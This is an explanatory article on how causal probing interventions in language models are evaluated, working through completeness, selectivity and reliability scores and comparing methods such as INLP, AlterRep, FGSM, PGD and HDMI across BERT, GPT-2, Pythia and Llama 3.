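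The repetition makes it unlikely that the ranking depends on a quirk of one probe design. It does less to rule out transfer between probes as an explanation, because an attack that transfers well would also work on a linear probe trained on different sentences. All the validation probes learned the same labels from embeddings of the same model, so they may have picked up the same features whether or not the model uses them.

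An intervention's effect on the interventional probe doesn't always transfer fully to the validation probe, though. At ε = 0.112 on BERT's last layer, the preprint reports a completeness of 0.89 for FGSM but only 0.73 for PGD. PGD has 40 steps to satisfy the interventional probe, so some of its extra optimisation probably exploits features of that probe that the validation probe doesn't share. The gap may also arise because PGD's smaller steps leave some values in the embedding closer to where they started.

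The results for Llama 3 are more uneven. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* reports completeness of 0.58 for FGSM and 0.54 for PGD on the Wikipedia sentences. On a set of matched sentence pairs with a distractor, FGSM reached 1.00 and PGD 0.37. A score as low as 0.37 means that either the attack did not transfer reliably between probes or the edits had already failed against the probe used to make them.

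The same experiments include an edit that uses no interventional probe and instead follows the gradient of the model's preference for one verb form over the other. On the Wikipedia sentences, the validation probe for Llama 3 measured a completeness of 0.94 for this edit, which can't be the result of transfer from another probe. So changes in the model's last layer that affect the verb also register on the validation probe. Ruling out misleading probe readings would require showing the converse, that any change that registers on the probe also affects the model.

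### Embeddings outside the normal range

Canby and colleagues train their validation probes only on unedited embeddings because the model's weights stay fixed during causal probing, so its later layers can't adapt to the edit. A probe trained on edited embeddings might learn to recover traces of the subject's number that the model can't use. By contrast, research on hiding attributes such as gender tries to guard against somebody training a new classifier on the edited embeddings, so researchers test the edit by training one themselves.

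But the probe and the model's later layers have both learned only from natural embeddings, so they may respond differently to an unnatural one. At α = 4, AlterRep moves the embedding in the two-number example to (−6.8, −5.6). The validation probe with weights (1, 0) then gives plural a probability of 0.999, so completeness is almost perfect. A linear probe becomes more confident the further an embedding lies from its boundary, even if no real sentence produces an embedding nearby.

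Selectivity has the same weakness. If the distractor probe's output changes after an edit, the edit may have overwritten the grammatical number of "keys", or it may have left that information in an embedding so unusual that the probe no longer decodes it correctly.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common interventions move embeddings outside their natural distribution. The paper examined three methods, none of which Canby and colleagues test. One adds the average difference between two classes to an embedding, another rebuilds an embedding from a limited set of learned features, and the third replaces part of one embedding with the corresponding part of another. With all three, the edited embeddings differed more from the natural ones than natural embeddings differ from each other.

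An unusual embedding is not always a problem. If later layers multiply the embedding by a matrix that sends the unusual part to zero, that part doesn't affect the rest of the computation. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless. They call divergence pernicious if it activates a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the edit. The same edit can invalidate one claim about the network without affecting another.

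Their example is a tiny network with three hidden units whose outputs add up to a score. A positive score means class A. Two inputs from class A score 0.25 and 0.5 through the first two units alone, and two inputs from class B score 0. Adding the average difference between the classes to the first class B input raises its score to 0.5, so the network now assigns it to class A, as intended. However, the whole 0.5 comes from the third unit, which is inactive for every natural input, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

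A validation probe applied to the edited embedding could not detect this, because the problem arises in later layers. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether such cases could be caught by discarding edits that land too far from natural embeddings. They added artificial pathways to GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B, and set them so that none was active on the unedited test sentences. By switching the pathways off, they could tell which successful edits had depended on them.

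They measured how well each warning sign separated the edits that worked by the wrong route from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two standard measures of distance from natural embeddings scored at most 0.62 on every task, including subject-verb agreement. On a gendered-pronoun task, they scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the edits that worked by the wrong route tended to lie closer to natural embeddings than the rest. Keeping an edit small or close to the training data would therefore not have been enough to make its success trustworthy.

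Liu and Chen devised a test that did better. It reruns the model after the edit while holding each later neuron within the range it shows on natural inputs with the same answer, and measures how much of the effect disappears. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its usual range and only their combination was abnormal, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

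It is less clear how often this happens without planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of edit on agreement sentences, which Liu and Chen had designed to avoid the directions that normally carry the information. Their test often misses abnormal combinations, so these figures could be too low. None of the edits came from the six methods that Canby and colleagues compare, so it is still unknown how far INLP, AlterRep or FGSM rely on hidden pathways.

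### The missing counterpart of a removed property

Researchers can at least compare the result of a counterfactual edit with the embedding of a real sentence. If the edit changes the subject of "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door" to plural, the edited embedding should resemble the one that the model produces for "the boys with the keys [MASK] the door". RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark for a different kind of intervention, uses such matched sentences. Canby and colleagues chose a design that doesn't need them, so that it also works with data without matched sentences.

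When an intervention removes number, there is no corresponding sentence to run through the model, because English has no version of "the boy" that is neither singular nor plural. The nearest natural cases are nouns like "sheep", whose form leaves the number open, but an embedding that is ambiguous between two numbers may not resemble one from which INLP has deleted the number. Canby and colleagues argue that validation probes may be unreliable on embeddings without number, because they were trained only on sentences whose subjects have one.

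They base the argument on a comparison of INLP with AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers in their implementation. On BERT's last layer, the preprint reports a completeness of 1.00 for AlterRep and 0.33 for INLP. Since the directions are identical, they attribute the gap mainly to the idea of removing a property, not to a flaw specific to INLP.

Even a perfect removal might score badly because of the probe's constant term. Suppose singular subjects lie at about 5 along a probe's direction and plural subjects at about 3. A constant term of −4 separates them, giving scores of about 1 and −1. INLP sets the position along this direction to 0 for every embedding, so they all score −4 and the probe gives plural a probability of 98%. The edit has removed every difference between singular and plural along this direction, but the probe's output is far from the even split that counts as complete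 removal.

The required even split is also debatable because the data are unbalanced. About 70% of the subjects are singular, so a classifier with no evidence about a particular sentence would do best to give singular a probability of 0.7. Canby and colleagues require 0.5 because the probe is meant to measure what the embedding encodes, and an embedding with no information about number should favour neither value. But they keep the 70% share in the validation probes' training data, and nothing in that process trains a probe to output 0.5 when the information is missing. If a probe output 0.7 instead, even a perfect removal would have a completeness of only about 0.6.

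INLP's low score may be only partly due to the probe. On BERT, INLP and RLACE were more complete when the validation probe was linear and could not detect the nonlinear information that their edits leave in place. A removal method may therefore score poorly on completeness because number information survived the edit, because the probe was applied to embeddings unlike its training data, or both, and the score alone does not show which. Training a new probe on the edited embeddings would show whether any information survived, but not whether the unchanged model could still use it.

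## How completeness, selectivity and reliability are calculated

A validation probe outputs a list of probabilities, one for each value that a property can take. Completeness compares the probe's output for the target property after the edit with the output that a perfect edit would have produced. Selectivity compares the output of the probe for a non-target property before and after the edit.

### Total variation distance

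Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods*, the preprint of the study, compare the lists using total variation distance. For two lists P and Q over the same k values, it is

d(P, Q) = ½ ( |p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₖ − qₖ| )

where p₁ is the probability that P gives to the first value, q₁ is the probability that Q gives to it, and so on. The ½ is there because any probability that one value loses goes to another, so adding up the gaps counts every move twice. If a probe's output goes from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.5), singular gains 0.3, plural loses 0.3, and the distance is 0.3. Identical lists have a distance of 0. Lists with nothing in common, such as certainty of singular and certainty of plural, have a distance of 1.

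The distance can also be calculated from the overlap between the lists, which makes the later formulas easier to follow. The overlap is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each value, and the distance is 1 minus the overlap. In the example, the overlap is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, so the distance is again 0.3.

Canby and colleagues note that any other distance with a range from 0 to 1 could replace total variation. Changing the distance would change the scores. If a probe gives plural a probability of 0.90, its output is 0.10 away from certainty by total variation but 0.23 away by Hellinger distance, a common alternative based on the square roots of the probabilities. The same edit would have a completeness of 0.90 with total variation and 0.77 with Hellinger distance, so scores from two studies are comparable only if both use the same distance.

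### Completeness of a counterfactual edit

A counterfactual edit should make the validation probe certain of the new value. Its completeness is

C = 1 − d(P̂, P\*)

where P̂ is the probe's output for the target property after the edit, and P\* is the goal, a list with 1 for the new value and 0 for every other value. The overlap between P̂ and P\* is the probability that P̂ gives to the new value, so completeness is simply that probability. If an edit to "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door" leaves the probe giving plural a probability of 0.90, its completeness is 0.90.

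In the two-number example from the previous sections, the validation probe gave singular a probability of 0.18 after the AlterRep edit with α = 1, so that edit has a completeness of 0.82. After the FGSM edit with ε = 2, the probe gave singular a probability of 0.50, so that edit has a completeness of 0.50.

For a property with more than two values, Canby and colleagues average the completeness over edits towards each of the other values. For example, a past-tense verb would get one edit towards the present and one towards the future. In the preprint's formula for this average, k is the number of alternative values, whereas in the removal formula k is the total number of values.

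The reported score is an average over the test sentences, so very different edits can have the same score of 0.90. The probe may assign the new value a probability of 0.90 in every sentence, or a probability of 1 in nine sentences out of ten and 0 in the tenth. In the second case, the edit fails completely on a tenth of the data, which matters if those sentences have something in common, such as a distractor.

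### Completeness of a removal edit

After a perfect removal, the probe should have no preference between the values. Its goal is the uniform distribution U, which gives each of the k values a probability of 1/k, and completeness is

C = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · d(P̂, U)

The fraction k/(k − 1) scales the distance so that the score can reach 0. The distance from the even split, U, is largest when the probe is certain of one value. The overlap with U is then 1/k, so the distance is 1 − 1/k, or (k − 1)/k, and multiplying by k/(k − 1) makes it 1. For singular and plural, k is 2, so the formula doubles the distance.

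Suppose the probe outputs 0.7 for singular and 0.3 for plural after a removal edit. The distance from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.2, which doubles to 0.4, so completeness is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. With three values and an output of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the distance from an even split is about 0.37. Multiplying by 3/2 instead of 2 gives 0.55, so completeness is 0.45.

A removal edit can also go too far. If the subject was singular and the edit leaves the probe at (0.2, 0.8), the embedding now looks plural, and completeness is 0.4. An edit that overshoots further, to (0.1, 0.9), scores 0.2, the same as one that leaves the probe at (0.9, 0.1). The score depends only on how far the output is from an even split, so an edit that reverses the subject's number can get the same result as one that barely changes it.

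Completeness therefore depends on the goal of the intervention. An output of (0.1, 0.9) has a completeness of 0.90 if the researcher was aiming for plural and 0.20 if the researcher was aiming for removal. The FGSM edit that left the probe at an even split has a completeness of 0.50 as a counterfactual edit, but would have scored the maximum of 1 as a removal.

### Why the goal of removal is an even split

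When the purpose of removal is to protect an attribute such as gender from newly trained classifiers, the right goal is the label distribution rather than an even split. A new classifier learns how common each value is from its labelled examples, even if the embeddings contain nothing useful. Protection has succeeded when the classifier can use only these overall shares to predict the attribute.

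Canby and colleagues point out that earlier evidence against removal methods came from studies of whether a model could be retrained to use the property afterwards, whereas causal probing is about what an existing model already uses. The goal therefore describes the content of a single embedding and does not depend on the share of singular subjects on Wikipedia.

The choice has a noticeable effect on the scores because 69.8% of the subjects in the preprint's test set are singular. A probe that falls back on this share after a removal scores only about 0.60 under the even-split goal, but it would score 1 under the label-distribution goal, where an exactly even split would score 0.72. (The largest possible distance from the label distribution is 0.698, and 1 − 0.198/0.698 is 0.72.)

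### Selectivity

A selective edit leaves the probe's output for every non-target property where it was. For one such property,

S = 1 − d(P̂, P) / m

where P is the probe's output for that property before the edit, P̂ is the output after it, and m is the largest distance that any edit could have moved it. In the preprint the formula for m is

m = max( 1 − min(P), max(P) )

where min(P) and max(P) are the smallest and largest probabilities in P. The second term is unnecessary. The smallest and largest probabilities add up to at most 1, so max(P) can never exceed 1 − min(P), and m is always 1 − min(P).

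The distance is largest when an edit makes the probe assign probability 1 to the value that was originally least likely. The overlap with the original output is then min(P), so the distance is 1 − min(P). No other output has a smaller overlap. Any output over k values gives at least one of them a probability of 1/k or more, and min(P) is at most 1/k. The original output also gives that value at least min(P), so the two outputs overlap by at least min(P).

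Suppose the distractor probe's output is (0.2, 0.8) before the edit, leaning towards plural because of "keys", and the edit to the subject moves it to (0.5, 0.5). The distance is 0.3 and the maximum possible distance, m, is 0.8. The edit has therefore done 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 of the possible damage, and selectivity is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625.

The score doesn't depend on the direction of the change, so an edit that strengthens the plural signal from "keys" also counts as unselective. This is appropriate because a stronger distractor could change the verb by itself. But such an edit can't lower selectivity as far as one that weakens the signal. From (0.2, 0.8), it can raise the probe's confidence in plural by at most 0.2, so selectivity can't fall below 0.75.

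Dividing by m also means that the same change in the distractor probe's output lowers selectivity more when the original probabilities were close to even. For example, a change of 0.3 from (0.01, 0.99) to (0.31, 0.69) gives a selectivity of 0.70, while the same change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2) gives 0.40. A distractor probe whose probabilities are often close to even therefore lowers selectivity scores even if the edits are no worse.

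Selectivity is 0 only if the edit completely reverses the non-target property, so that the probe's probability moves entirely from one value to the other. An edit that erases all information about the number of the distractor "keys", taking the probe from near certainty to an even split, still has a selectivity of about 0.5.

The selectivity score for erasing a property from certainty to an even split depends on how many values the property has. The score is 0.33 for a three-valued property and 0.20 for a five-valued one. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* scores edits with the same formulas, but uses a three-valued distractor property for the Wikipedia sentences and a five-valued property for its other test sets. A score of 0.5 on any of those sets therefore means milder damage than the same score on a two-valued property.

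### Combining the two scores

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity:

R = 2CS / (C + S)

For the counterfactual edit with a completeness (C) of 0.90 and a selectivity (S) of 0.625, reliability is the harmonic mean, 1.125 / 1.525, or about 0.74. The arithmetic mean would be about 0.76. The two means differ by (C − S)² / (2(C + S)), so they are close when the scores are similar, and the difference grows as one score drops further below the other.

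Canby and colleagues compare reliability to the F1 score, which is also a harmonic mean, in this case of a classifier's precision and recall. Precision is the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds. A classifier that labels everything positive has perfect recall, and a causal probing intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but the harmonic mean stops both from getting a good overall score.

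The following table shows scores for five edits to the same sentence. Before any edit, the validation probe's (singular, plural) probabilities are (0.95, 0.05) for the subject and (0.2, 0.8) for the distractor.

| Edit | Subject after | Distractor after | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, towards plural | (0.10, 0.90) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
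| Counterfactual, does nothing | (0.95, 0.05) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Removal, falls short | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Removal, overshoots | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Removal, does nothing | (0.95, 0.05) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.55 |

If reliability were the arithmetic mean of completeness and selectivity, an edit that does nothing would always score at least 0.5. It would score higher than an edit with 0.49 on both measures, even though the second edit has some effect. Reliability is instead the harmonic mean, which can't exceed twice the lower of the two scores, so a completeness of 0.05 limits reliability to at most 0.10 whatever the selectivity. The choice of mean also affects which strength setting counts as a method's best, because Canby and colleagues report each method at the setting with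 the highest reliability.

However, the score of an edit that does nothing depends on whether it is judged as a counterfactual edit or as a removal. As a counterfactual edit, its completeness is the probability that the probe already gave to the wrong value. In BERT's earlier layers, where the validation probe was wrong about up to a tenth of the subjects, its average completeness could be around 0.1 if the probe was confident in its mistakes. As a removal, it can score much higher. If the probe started at (0.6, 0.4), leaving the embedding alone has a completeness of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.89, so a removal score is hard to interpret without knowing how confident the probe was before the edit.

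The harmonic mean gives completeness and selectivity equal weight, so an edit with completeness of 0.90 and selectivity of 0.625 has the same reliability score as one with those values swapped. The first edit is better suited to showing that BERT does not use an encoding, and the second to showing that it does. The reliability score is convenient for ranking methods, but anyone choosing a method for an experiment needs both the completeness and selectivity scores.

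### Averaging before combining

Reliability is the harmonic mean of average completeness and average selectivity over the test set. The preprint's wording suggests that reliability is calculated for each sentence and then averaged, but its figures do not fit that description. For five of the six methods, the harmonic mean of the two averages matches the reported reliability to four decimal places. FGSM, for example, has averages of 0.8923 and 0.3994, whose harmonic mean is the reported 0.5518. The exception is AlterRep, whose averages of 1.0000 and 0.7842 would give 0.8790. The preprint reports 0.8346, so at least one of the three reported numbers is probably a mistake.

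Averaging completeness and selectivity before combining them matters because high averages can come from different sentences. For example, an edit might change the subject perfectly but reverse the distractor in one sentence, for a completeness of 1 and a selectivity of 0, and do nothing in another, for a completeness of 0 and a selectivity of 1. Each edit has a reliability of 0, but both averages are 0.5, so the reported reliability is also 0.5. Averaging first never lowers the result, so the reported figure is an upper limit on the average reliability of the individual edits.

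Averaging first is practical because selectivity requires a distractor, and about 83% of the sentences have none, so they can't have reliability scores of their own. Average selectivity can therefore describe only the other 17%, while average completeness can describe all the sentences. This mismatch could affect reliability if edits behave differently when a distractor is present. Computing completeness separately for sentences with a distractor would show whether it does.

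### Hitting a line and crossing it

Canby and colleagues argue that removal and counterfactual methods can be compared directly because both forms of completeness range from 0 to 1. They add that their evaluation favours neither type of method, because it uses the same validation probes and test sentences for every edit. But a shared range doesn't mean that the two types' goals are equally hard to reach.

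Counterfactual and removal edits need different probe scores, where the score is the number that σ turns into a probability. Suppose a positive score now means plural. To reach a completeness of 0.90, a counterfactual edit towards plural needs a score of at least 2.2, and higher scores increase completeness further. A removal edit needs a probability between 0.45 and 0.55 to reach the same completeness, so its score must be between −0.2 and 0.2, close to the probe's decision boundary at 0.

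A confident probe widens the gap. With a linear probe whose weights have length 1, these scores are also distances in the space of embeddings. If the weights are five times as large, the boundary stays where it is, so the probe classifies every embedding the same way, but the scores grow five times as fast. The same counterfactual edit now needs to go only 0.44 past the boundary, and the same removal edit has to land within 0.04 of it.

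The scores can diverge widely in an extreme case, such as an edit that scrambles the embeddings so that the probe becomes certain of singular in a random half of the sentences and certain of plural in the other half. Nobody could recover whether a sentence was originally singular or plural, so the edit would successfully protect that attribute. Yet its average completeness as a removal is 0, because the probe is never undecided. Its average completeness as a counterfactual edit is 0.5, because the probe lands on the target value about half the time.

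Low removal scores are still meaningful despite this asymmetry. If the probe reads the embedding correctly and still predicts a value with high confidence after a removal, the embedding has not reached the state the experiment needs, however difficult that state is to reach. The scores are weaker evidence that removal methods change the encoding less. INLP and AlterRep can use the same classifiers and push embeddings in the same directions, but AlterRep's score rises with any extra distance beyond the boundary, while INLP's falls with any error on either side.

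### Damage to properties that nobody measures

When a study measures several non-target properties, Canby and colleagues compute selectivity for each and take the average. Their main experiments measure only one, the number of the distractor. An edit that changes the subject to plural and leaves the number of "keys" unchanged would therefore have perfect selectivity, even if it erased everything the embedding at [MASK] contains about tense or about which actions apply to doors.

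The distractor's number is still a sensible property to pick because it is the same kind of information as the subject's number, is correlated with it in the data, and could plausibly affect the verb. Leaving it intact is a demanding test of an edit, but only for damage that comes from confusing two similar properties. A gradient edit that changes all 768 values in an embedding may do most of its damage elsewhere. The preprint expresses hope that later work will apply the measures to tasks with many more properties.

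Scores from *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* show how much selectivity depends on the choice of non-target property. For test sets drawn from CausalGym, a collection of grammatical sentence pairs, this property was the most recent preposition among the last 12 tokens, in five categories: none, "of", "in", "with"/"by", and any other. One set tests reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and "themselves" in sentences with a relative clause after the subject. On this set, all four methods had a selectivity of 1.0000 on both Llama 3 and Pythia-70M. On the matching set with a prepositional phrase after the subject, selectivity ranged from 0.52 to 1.00.

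The same four methods probably got perfect scores on the sentences with relative clauses because few or none of those sentences contain a preposition, so the probe had only one answer to learn and gave it however the edit changed the embedding. This is more likely than the methods becoming flawless because the sentence structure changed. If this explanation is right, the perfect scores don't measure side effects, and the reliability scores on that set depend only on completeness.

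Measuring more properties has limited benefit because averaging their scores can hide severe damage to one of them. If an edit completely erases one two-valued property and leaves nine others untouched, its average selectivity is about 0.95. Reporting the lowest score alongside the average would reveal the damage. Each additional property also needs its own labelled sentences and validation probe, so researchers can measure only the properties they thought to check and were able to label.

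The same limitation applies to comparisons between removal methods. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* finds that these two methods remove information in a more targeted way than earlier methods. A selectivity score based on the distractor's number would reflect that advantage only if the extra damage done by the earlier methods affected that number.

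Comparison edits can provide some of the information missing from the scores. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026), which studies networks that predict how an environment develops over time, cites Canby and colleagues on the need for selectivity and says that an edit's effect must also be distinguishable from the effects of doing nothing, of a random edit and of an edit aimed at the wrong target. For subject-verb agreement, a random edit of the same size would show how much of a change in the verb comes from disturbing the embedding at all, including properties that no probe has been trained to detect.

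## Which methods score best

No method scores best on all five models that Canby and colleagues tested. AlterRep clearly scores best on BERT's last layer, but the gradient methods score best on GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia. In the largest Pythia model, AlterRep falls below even INLP by the last layer, although INLP is the removal method that supplies AlterRep's directions.

### Scores on BERT's last layer

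The table gives each method's scores on the 305,000 or so Wikipedia test sentences, at the strength setting where its reliability is highest.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Counterfactual, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.835 | α = 0.1 |
| FGSM | Counterfactual, gradient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.552 | ε = 0.112 |
| AutoAttack | Counterfactual, gradient | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.514 | ε = 0.112 |
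| PGD | Counterfactual, gradient | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.509 | ε = 0.112 |
| INLP | Removal, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.464 | rank 8 |
| RLACE | Removal, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.429 | rank 33 |

The discrepancy in the previous section came from a misprint in AlterRep's selectivity. One preprint gives it as 0.7842, but a later one gives 0.7162, and the harmonic mean of 0.7162 and AlterRep's completeness of 1.0000 is the reported reliability, 0.8346.

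The gradient methods alter the distractor's number more than their reliability scores suggest. Erasing that number entirely would still leave a selectivity of at least 0.5, but FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack all average 0.40 or less. On average, they change the distractor probe's output more than total erasure would, so in many sentences they push "keys" well towards the opposite number. If BERT switches from "opens" to "open" after such an edit, there is no way to tell whether the subject or the distractor caused the switch.

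INLP and RLACE damage the distractor less but leave most of the target property in place. INLP's completeness of 0.33 for removal means the validation probe still assigns about 83% probability, on average, to the value it rates most likely. For RLACE the figure is about 85%. Canby and colleagues say the two methods are highly selective because they are designed to limit collateral damage. Some of that selectivity may also come from the edits changing so little.

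The gaps between the three families are far larger than the standard errors, which are below 0.002 for every score. The order within the gradient family is less certain, because AutoAttack leads PGD by only 0.004 and the standard errors account for the choice of test sentences but not for retraining the probes with a different random seed.

#### How the best setting was chosen

The preprint mentions no separate sentences for choosing the strength setting, so Canby and colleagues appear to have picked each method's best setting on the same test sentences they used to score the method.

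Taking a method's best score would usually overstate its performance, because part of any best score is luck. Here the best score is chosen from 41 ranks for the removal methods and 29 values of ε for the gradient methods, but the errors are so small that luck would add a few thousandths at most.

The bigger drawback is practical. These scores depend on using the right setting for the model and layer, and finding it takes labelled distractors and a set of validation probes. Using the ε = 0.112 from BERT's last layer in another model might not give a comparable score, since that model's embeddings may be on a quite different scale.

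### GPT-2 and the Pythia models

GPT-2 is a 2019 OpenAI model, and Pythia is a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI trained in many sizes. The comparison uses Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). All four models predict the next word from the words before it, unlike BERT, which fills in a blank using the words on both sides.

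The results on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B look very different from BERT's. On GPT-2's last layer, PGD reaches a reliability of 0.98, compared with 0.51 on BERT, while INLP drops to 0.106. On Pythia-6.9B, FGSM reaches 0.951 and AlterRep only 0.519.

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so a reliability of R limits the lower of the two scores. That score is at most R, because a harmonic mean is never below the smaller of its two numbers, and at least R / (2 − R), because the other score can't exceed 1.

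| Model and method | Reliability | Lower of the two scores lies between |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, PGD | 0.98 | 0.96 and 0.98 |
| GPT-2, INLP | 0.106 | 0.06 and 0.11 |
| Pythia-6.9B, FGSM | 0.951 | 0.91 and 0.95 |
| Pythia-6.9B, AlterRep | 0.519 | 0.35 and 0.52 |

PGD on GPT-2 and FGSM on Pythia-6.9B must have scored above 0.9 on both measures. They almost fully changed the model's representation of the subject's number and barely changed its representation of the distractor's. INLP's weakness on GPT-2 is almost certainly low completeness. If it were low selectivity, a lower rank would have fixed it, because INLP at rank 0 changes nothing and so is perfectly selective.

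Gradient edits damage the distractor badly in BERT but only a little in GPT-2, perhaps partly because the edits take place at different positions. BERT has a [MASK] token at the verb's position, and the embedding there has to collect information about both nouns from elsewhere in the sentence. GPT-2 reads left to right and has no such token. It predicts the verb from the embedding of the word before it, which is the distractor in the sentences that count towards selectivity. In "the boy with the keys", for example, the edit changes the embedding of "keys".

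An embedding may well represent its own word's number more strongly, and more separately from the subject's number, than [MASK] represents the number of a neighboring word. The validation results fit this explanation, since the probes predict the distractor's number more accurately in what is probably Pythia-160M than in BERT. But nobody has tested the explanation directly, and BERT also differs from the other models in its training and data.

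Canby and colleagues ran only INLP, AlterRep and FGSM on the two larger Pythia models, so FGSM ranked first of just three methods on Pythia-6.9B. PGD might have scored higher than FGSM, as it did on some models, or lower, as it did on BERT.

### Results by layer

Embeddings change from layer to layer, so a method that works at the end of a model may not work in the middle. Canby and colleagues repeated the comparison in every layer, again using each method's best setting for that layer. Gradient methods scored higher than linear ones in almost every layer. The exception is BERT's layers 10 to 12, where AlterRep scores highest.

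In BERT's layers 1 to 9, all three gradient methods score higher than AlterRep, and INLP and RLACE come last in nearly every layer. The highest score in BERT comes from PGD and FGSM in layer 4. In the later layers, the gradient methods start to disturb the distractor at lower values of ε, before they have fully altered the subject.

Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number nonlinearly in its early and middle layers and more linearly towards the end. This fits Davies and Khakzar's point that information has to be linearly separable by the final layer but not before. Canby and colleagues argue that when linear boundaries are enough, using a more flexible method only adds ways to do harm.

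These results bear on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode most or all features as directions in embedding space. Much of the support for it comes from studies of a model's input or final layer. Canby and colleagues say that evidence from the final layer may not carry over to earlier ones, but they don't claim that their results confirm or refute the hypothesis.

Even this modest interpretation is hard to reconcile with the results for newer models. The argument about the last layer also applies to Pythia-6.9B, which, like BERT, turns its last embedding into word scores with a linear step. If linear encoding were the reason AlterRep scored best, it should also score best on Pythia, but it scores 0.43 lower than FGSM. Either INLP's classifiers miss the directions that matter in Pythia, or something other than linearity determines which method scores higher.

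The advantage could have several explanations, because the two families differ in more than the type of probe they use. AlterRep moves an embedding along a few directions, while FGSM changes every component by the same small amount. Running FGSM with a linear probe would help separate these explanations. If it did as well as FGSM with a neural network, the advantage would come from the type of edit and would not be evidence about how the model stores grammatical number. The comparison doesn't include this test. It also has no nonlinear removal method, so the three nonlinear methods are also the three gradient-based counterfactual methods.

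### How the conclusions changed

The preprints covered only BERT, where the counterfactual methods all beat the removal methods in the last layer. Canby and colleagues attributed this gap to the idea of removing a property itself, mainly because AlterRep scored 0.835 and INLP only 0.464 with the same classifiers.

On the last layer of Pythia-6.9B, the order reverses, and INLP, a removal method, is more reliable than AlterRep, its counterfactual counterpart. This suggests that removal is not inherently the weaker kind of edit.

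The published abstract, from December 2025, therefore makes no claim about removal. It reports that every method trades off completeness and selectivity, that more complete and reliable methods affect the model's behaviour more, and that nonlinear interventions are "almost always" more reliable than linear ones. The last claim is broader than in the BERT-only preprint, whose conclusion limited the advantage of nonlinear methods to early and middle layers and explicitly said it did not hold for later ones.

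The older argument still has some force. INLP's score of 0.106 on GPT-2 is the lowest quoted here, and a validation probe may still misread embeddings from which an edit has deleted grammatical number. But the effect of this misreading on the scores evidently varies too much between models to support a general ranking. The study supports the view that counterfactual edits are better than removals only for BERT.

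AlterRep uses the same directions as INLP but adds a push to the far side of the boundary, so when INLP does better, that push must be lowering AlterRep's score. The push would reduce selectivity if its direction also carried the distractor's number, and results on another Pythia model, described below, suggest that this happens.

### HDMI, an edit without an interventional probe

All six methods depend on an interventional probe, which may represent grammatical number differently from the model. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (May 2026) proposes a method that doesn't need one, called hidden-state driven margin intervention (HDMI). HDMI gets the direction of the edit from the model's own choice between two words.

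Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. At the last layer, a word's logit is the dot product of the embedding with a list of numbers for that word, plus a constant. The lists for the two verb forms are u_open and u_opens. HDMI moves the embedding in small steps that increase the margin, which is the logit of the wanted word minus the logit of the original one.

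The gradient of this margin at the last layer is simply u_open − u_opens. It does not depend on the embedding, so it's the same at every step, and K steps of size α add up to a single one:

h′ = h + Kα (u_open − u_opens)

The experiments use 30 steps of size 1. For a given pair of verb forms, HDMI therefore adds the same vector, 30 times the difference between the two lists, to every last-layer embedding. The reported comparison edits the last layer; in earlier layers, the gradient would pass through the rest of the network and vary from sentence to sentence.

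The paper also explains why HDMI lowers the original word's logit as well as raising the new one's. If u_opens were twice u_open, any edit that raised the logit of "open" would raise that of "opens" by twice as much, increasing the original verb's lead. Among all edits of a given length, the one along u_open − u_opens raises the new word's logit most relative to the original's. In a test on Llama 3, dropping the original word from the calculation cut completeness from 0.94 to 0.74 and left selectivity at 0.81.

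#### Results on the Wikipedia sentences

The paper compares HDMI with AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on Llama-3-8B-Instruct (8 billion parameters) and Pythia-70M (70 million). Completeness is again the probability that a separate validation probe assigns to the new value. The probe reads the last-layer embedding that the method has edited.

| Method | Llama 3: completeness | Selectivity | Reliability | Pythia-70M: completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
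|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The appendix lists different figures for PGD on Pythia-70M, including a reliability of 0.47 instead of 0.61. All three numbers in that row match those for PGD on Llama 3, so the appendix most likely repeats the Llama 3 row by mistake.

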